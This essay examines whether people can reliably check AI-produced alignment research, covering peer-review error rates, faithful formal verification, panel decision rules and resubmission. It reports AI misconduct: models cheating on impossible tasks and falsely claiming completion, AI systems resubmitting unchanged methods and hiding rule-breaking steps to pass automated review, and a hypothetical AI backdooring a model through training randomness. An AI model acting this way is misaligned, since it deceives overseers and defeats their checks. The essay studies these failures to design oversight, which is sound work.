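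When the author is an AI system, reviewing a paper can take longer than writing it, even if reviewing is no harder than before. FARS, the system that Pal and Mueller studied, wrote a paper about every two and a half hours, so 12 hours of reviewing would take almost five times as long as the writing.

Machine-checked mathematics fits Leike's claim much better. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

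Leike himself made an exception for work designed to deceive. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. An evaluator who did not know this was possible would read the training code and approve it.

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that even without malice, a client who doesn't understand a subject cannot tell a real expert from a confident bad one, and may not notice when the work has failed. Trial and error won't help, because nobody tries to fix a failure they haven't noticed. Better AI experts wouldn't solve this either, so Wentworth advised people to become more expert themselves.

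A reader commented below the essay that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it. If that were false, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else. Leike made the same point, and it is a good argument that checking isn't hopeless. But it only shows that people can recognise some correct work, which doesn't mean they can reject all the incorrect work. The BMJ's expert reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in a paper.

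Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that how well people can evaluate research depends on the kind of work. He expects them to evaluate experimental work reasonably well because they can test its predictions, and formal work because they can check the mathematics. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, where people can only think and argue. Philosophers and political thinkers have worked this way for centuries and still disagree about a great deal.

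Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Evidence of this is harder to get for an AI system, so the paper itself needs more scrutiny.

According to one exchange in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a person can usually check an AI system's report that an analysis is missing something, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Peer review shows the same asymmetry. The physicists who set the *TheoPhysEval* problems recognised their own errors when they looked again at their disputed solutions, but they had not found them unprompted. Leike's claim therefore seems right about confirming a specific fault, but much too optimistic about finding one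 or establishing that there are none.

Training can make faults in AI-produced research harder to find. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal by Leike, objected that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects research that fools them. Someone replied that it is very unclear how big this problem is for alignment research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect AI-produced alignment research to contain undetected errors even if the AI systems have no hidden aims, partly because these systems are trained for human approval and partly because they make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI system doing research might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They argue from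 such mechanisms and have not measured whether reviewers catch fewer errors in AI-produced research than in human research.

Kong and colleagues cite a result that offers some indirect support. AI-generated research ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did once someone carried them out, so reviewers who had read only the proposals would have overrated the AI systems.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. Checking research could be one such limit if AI systems keep producing it faster than people can evaluate it. They also want defences against AI risks that do not depend on alignment alone, which would matter if reviewers missed errors in alignment research.

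### Merit and correctness

One objection to using any of the conference evidence is that peer review mostly judges merit. Two committees can agree that everything in a paper is true but disagree about whether it is interesting enough for NeurIPS. The objection largely holds for the headline figures, since few of the 2021 disagreements involved a fatal flaw and many concerned borderline papers.

But the objection does not explain why the BMJ's reviewers missed most of the planted errors. At NeurIPS, Liu and colleagues found that committees overlapped less on concrete claims about a paper than on general judgments, such as that it lacked novelty. If reviewers differed only in taste, we would expect the opposite. If agreement between committees is a poor measure of correctness, Leike also cannot use it to show that people are good at evaluating research.

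Reviewers might still catch more errors if correctness were their only task. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a proposal for NeurIPS to review papers for technical correctness and let readers judge their importance, as the journal PLOS One does. Duplicate review at such a journal would be a fairer test of how reliably people judge correctness. The closest existing evidence comes from the trial-reporting checklist described earlier. Junior researchers whose only task was to apply the checklist found far more of the reporting gaps than the journals' ordinary reviewers did.

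That is a good reason to have overseers judge separately whether a claim in AI-produced research is true and whether it is worth using. Separate judgments also stop an exciting result from getting a more lenient check, which seems to have happened with the orthopaedic papers that reported positive findings.

### Checking the right claim

Reviewers need to establish what a claim says before they can judge whether it is true. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, and about 42% of their main results had versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point out that a successful check covers only what the computer received. An AI system usually prepares that input and may have changed the claim in the process.

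Sometimes a formal proof or script differs only slightly from the paper's text. In one published Lean version of a Navier–Stokes proof, an estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the text had m + 4. Lean also assigns the value 0 to the smallest element of an empty set, which can make an undefined quantity look well defined. Outside mathematics, a script might exclude different participants from those the paper describes, yet run without error and print a significant result.

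Eigner and colleagues cite a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful to the original text. More AI checking may not help much. A 2026 project translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning, but many of the formal statements turned out to be wrong.

Eigner and colleagues propose writing down the claims in the author's own words before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim with something easier to verify. Each tool then works from that fixed wording. If a second tool instead translated the first tool's code, it would copy any misreading of the claim, and their agreement would not show that either had read it correctly. An auditor translates each check back into an ordinary sentence, such as "the code tests the identity only for a = 2 and b = 3", and compares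 it with the claim.

The auditor also changes one assumption or piece of data at a time and repeats the check. If a theorem needs a function to be continuous but the proof still passes without that condition, something is wrong with either the theorem or its translation. Rerunning an experiment is also much more useful when the auditor makes such a change. In The AI Scientist's case, removing the items that appeared in both the training and test data would have shown whether the result depended on them.

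In this procedure, people first state the claims, then review how the tools interpreted them, decide what to do about each mismatch, and confirm a record of which choices were theirs and which were the AI system's. If a claim is ambiguous in a way that could affect the answer, the tools check both readings. In the example Eigner and colleagues ran, one reading of a claim was true and the other false. That example had only two claims, so it shows how the procedure works but not how often it fails.

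### Independent readers and rebuttals

Most claims outside mathematics still need human or AI reviewers, and reviewers are most useful when they tend to miss different things. The comparison with human experts showed that AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms more than people do, so a mixed panel is better than several copies of one model. Eigner and colleagues also recommend combining different methods for software, such as pairing a formal proof with a numerical calculation. They acknowledge that this may help less than expected, because programs that different teams wrote independently are known to fail on some of the same problems.

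Shared mistakes matter even more when overseers combine many results. Suppose ten AI-written papers support the same conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than half of them are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to 1 in 10. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overseer could approve every paper correctly, given its stated uncertainty, and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Listing the assumptions the papers share would expose some of this risk, but only from assumptions someone has noticed.

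Once the reviewers have written down their objections separately, the AI author can reply, because some objections are wrong. But a reply should count only as far as someone can check it. If the author reports a new experiment, it should supply the code, the data and a complete log of its runs, including the failed ones, stored where the author cannot edit it. Without the full log, a reviewer can't tell whether the author ran the experiment once or picked the best of twenty runs. A promise to add something later should not count, since authors at ICLR and EMNLP left out about a quarter of the changes they promised.

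Records are needed because AI models sometimes cheat or misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples. Both models are now out of date, and impossible tasks are unusually likely to prompt cheating. But a reviewer who demands an experiment that the AI author cannot run creates much the same situation.

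Wording can also exaggerate what a check established. Eigner and colleagues describe a scheme in which a tool may report "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate. It labels a claim "checked on examples" if it tested a few cases, and "numerically supported" if the claim rests on approximate calculations. The same rule would suit rebuttals, where a reviewer might otherwise read "we verified this" as any of the three.

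Another safeguard is to have someone who has not read the author's defence make the final judgment. Eigner and colleagues show their auditor the claim, the source text and the finished checks, but not the reasoning of the system that built the checks. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Evaluators in the RLHF experiment approved more wrong answers after training had made the model more persuasive, and grant reviewers shifted their scores towards invented ones that came with no arguments. No trial has compared judges who read a rebuttal with judges who saw only the evidence it contained.

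Keeping the author's defence from the judge has a drawback, because arguments sometimes help. In the debate experiments, judges who could not read the text were right far more often after hearing both sides, but those judges heard an opponent too and had little else to go on. When the judge can examine the work directly, one reviewer could read the defence, extract its factual claims and have them checked. The judge would then receive the original objection and the results of those checks, without the author's argument. If the work is too large for the judge to examine, hearing both the author and an opponent is probably better than hearing neither.

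### Measuring the reviewers

All these steps depend on people whose error rates are unknown. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats human oversight as another verification stage whose reliability someone has to establish. It also criticises projects that present a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without saying what that person checks, what they can see or how often they are right.

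One way for overseers to estimate how often a review panel detects fatal flaws is to have a second panel review a sample of the same papers. NeurIPS did this for a tenth of its papers, which added about 10% more work. If the second panel finds fatal flaws in ten papers, and the first panel had found them in six of those papers, the first panel's estimated detection rate is 60%. This estimate is probably too high, because the flaws the second panel finds will tend to be the easy ones. It is also imprecise, since six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

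Planted errors give better estimates because the overseers know every error and can plant as many as they need. If a panel catches 64 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 54% and 73%. Reviewers must not know which papers contain the errors, and someone has to make sure those papers are never used. The sample should also include sound papers, because a panel could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Leike suggested a similar test in 2022, in which researchers deliberately make an AI system's answers slightly better or worse and measure whether evaluators can tell.

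It is difficult to choose which errors to plant. A faulty randomisation procedure tests whether reviewers notice the mistakes people make, but an AI author may make others. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an AI agent to hide errors throughout a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would be a stricter test than the BMJ's because the errors would be deliberately hard to see. Overseers could also reuse real errors that AI systems have made, such as The AI Scientist's overlap between training and test data. Even then, a good score would apply only to the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

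### Choosing a decision rule

When two panels judge the same work, someone has to decide what happens if they disagree. The 2021 NeurIPS counts show that this decision strongly affects how many papers are accepted.

| Rule | Papers accepted, of 882 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if either committee accepts | 302 | 34.2% |
| Accept if either accepts, unless the chairs confirm a fatal flaw | 298 | 33.8% |
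| Follow one committee (average of the two) | 200.5 | 22.7% |
| Accept only if both accept | 99 | 11.2% |

The same reviews can therefore produce three times as many acceptances under one rule as under another. The lenient and strict rules differ only in how they treat the 203 disputed papers, so the choice depends on how many of those papers are flawed and on what each kind of mistake costs. Requiring both committees to accept is better when

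cost of a wrong acceptance / cost of a wrong rejection > sound disputed papers / flawed disputed papers

If 183 of the 203 disputed papers were sound and 20 were flawed, the strict rule would be better once a wrong acceptance did more than about nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If half were flawed, it would be better whenever a wrong acceptance did more harm than a wrong rejection. We can't tell from the NeurIPS data which case is closer, because nobody knows how many of the disputed papers were sound.

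Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 papers, 100 of which have a fatal flaw. Each panel catches 64% of the flawed papers, as three independent reviewers would at the BMJ's detection rate, and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones. The two panels make their mistakes independently. The last two columns show the total harm from errors, counting each wrong rejection as 1.

| Rule | Flawed papers accepted | Sound papers rejected | Total cost if a wrong acceptance costs 3 | Total cost if a wrong acceptance costs 10 |
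|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if either panel accepts | 59 | 36 | 213 | 626 |
| Follow one panel | 36 | 180 | 288 | 540 |
| Accept only if both accept | 13 | 324 | 363 | 454 |

The panels would disagree about 288 sound papers and 46 flawed ones, so the strict rule is best when a wrong acceptance does more than 6.25 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Below that ratio, the lenient rule is best. However, the strict rule rejects more than a third of the sound papers. It would also lose its advantage if both panels overlooked exactly the same flawed papers, because requiring two acceptances would still let 36 flawed papers through.

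In most sciences, later work corrects some wrong acceptances. Bowkis and colleagues argue that correction may come too late in alignment research, because a mistaken conclusion that an AI system is safe could lead its developers to release it before anyone finds the error. A wrong acceptance could then easily do hundreds of times as much harm as a wrong rejection. By contrast, a strict rule for accepting routine, harmless results about crop pests would mostly waste good work. Wrong rejections may also do less harm when the author is an AI system, since it can often produce another result quickly, but this does not apply to a rare discovery.

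Overseers could postpone their decision on the 334 papers the panels disagreed on until they had run their most demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment. If those checks were perfect, only 13 flawed papers would be accepted and only 36 sound ones rejected, which is better than under any of the three rules. Both panels missed the flaws in those 13 papers, so they would be accepted under any rule for handling disagreements.

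NeurIPS's fatal-flaw rule gives more weight to a specific error than to a low score. An overseer could adopt a stronger version in which a single documented error blocks a paper until someone shows the objection is wrong or the author fixes the problem. One reviewer who found a false step in a proof could then stop the paper even if seven others liked it. Vague dislike would not be enough to block a paper, which should limit how many sound papers the rule delays.

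### Resubmitted papers

Even a strict decision rule fails if authors can keep resubmitting. A panel that catches 64% of fatally flawed papers accepts 36 out of 100. If authors can resubmit the other 64 unchanged to a new panel with the same catch rate, it accepts about 23 more. The chance that a flawed paper is accepted within n tries is 1 − 0.64ⁿ, which reaches 89% after five.

The table follows the same 1,000 papers, assuming that the author resubmits every rejected paper unchanged and that each new panel knows nothing about the earlier panels.

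| Try | Flawed papers accepted | Sound papers accepted | Flawed share of the papers accepted on this try | Share of all flawed papers accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 720 | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | 23 | 144 | 14% | 59% |
| 3 | 15 | 29 | 34% | 74% |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 62% | 83% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 84% | 89% |

Acceptance on the fifth try is much weaker evidence that a paper is sound than acceptance on the first. In this example, about one in twenty of the papers accepted on the first try is flawed, compared with five in six of those accepted after four rejections. The fifth panel is as accurate as the first, and its reviews may look just as favourable, so nobody could tell the two groups apart without a record of the earlier rejections.

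The 89% figure assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. In the earlier example, where half the errors were easy to find and half were hard, three reviewers would catch 52% of them on the first submission. After five submissions, about 42% of the papers with an easy flaw and almost all of those with a hard one would have passed, an average of 71%. Resubmission would then help flawed papers less, mainly because 48% would already have passed the first time.

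Human authors also resubmit rejected papers, often with good reason, and more than a third of those that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared elsewhere. But each attempt usually takes them months, whereas an AI system can try again within minutes, and some already have. Anthropic (2026) had AI systems develop methods for correcting alignment failures and excluded 2.4% of the results because of cheating. One of the main forms of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score. Another was hiding a rule-breaking step so that the method would pass an automated review.

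A record helps most if it includes the reason for each rejection, because confirming a known flaw is much easier than finding it. Suppose each later panel has a 95% chance of confirming a fatal flaw it has read about in the record. The first panel still accepts 36 of the 100 flawed papers, but only about 12 of the other 64 are accepted in the next four tries. The share accepted within five tries falls from 89% to 48%.

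A record of earlier objections would be more useful than a count of rejections, which could also be unfair. A sound paper that one panel rejected by mistake would have that rejection counted against it in every later review, and ICML's junior reviewers scored a paper almost one point lower out of ten when they knew it was a resubmission. A new panel could avoid some of this bias by writing its own assessment before reading the record. It would then check each earlier objection against the current version, which gives an author who has fixed the problem a fair chance.

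The review record also has to be tied to a paper's claim rather than its file, because an AI author can change the title, wording and figures in a few minutes without fixing a flawed experiment. It could also submit twenty slightly different papers based on that experiment at once, which would give it twenty chances at acceptance without resubmitting any of them. Overseers could link papers that rely on the same data, code or runs, and share any objection to one paper with the reviewers of all the others.
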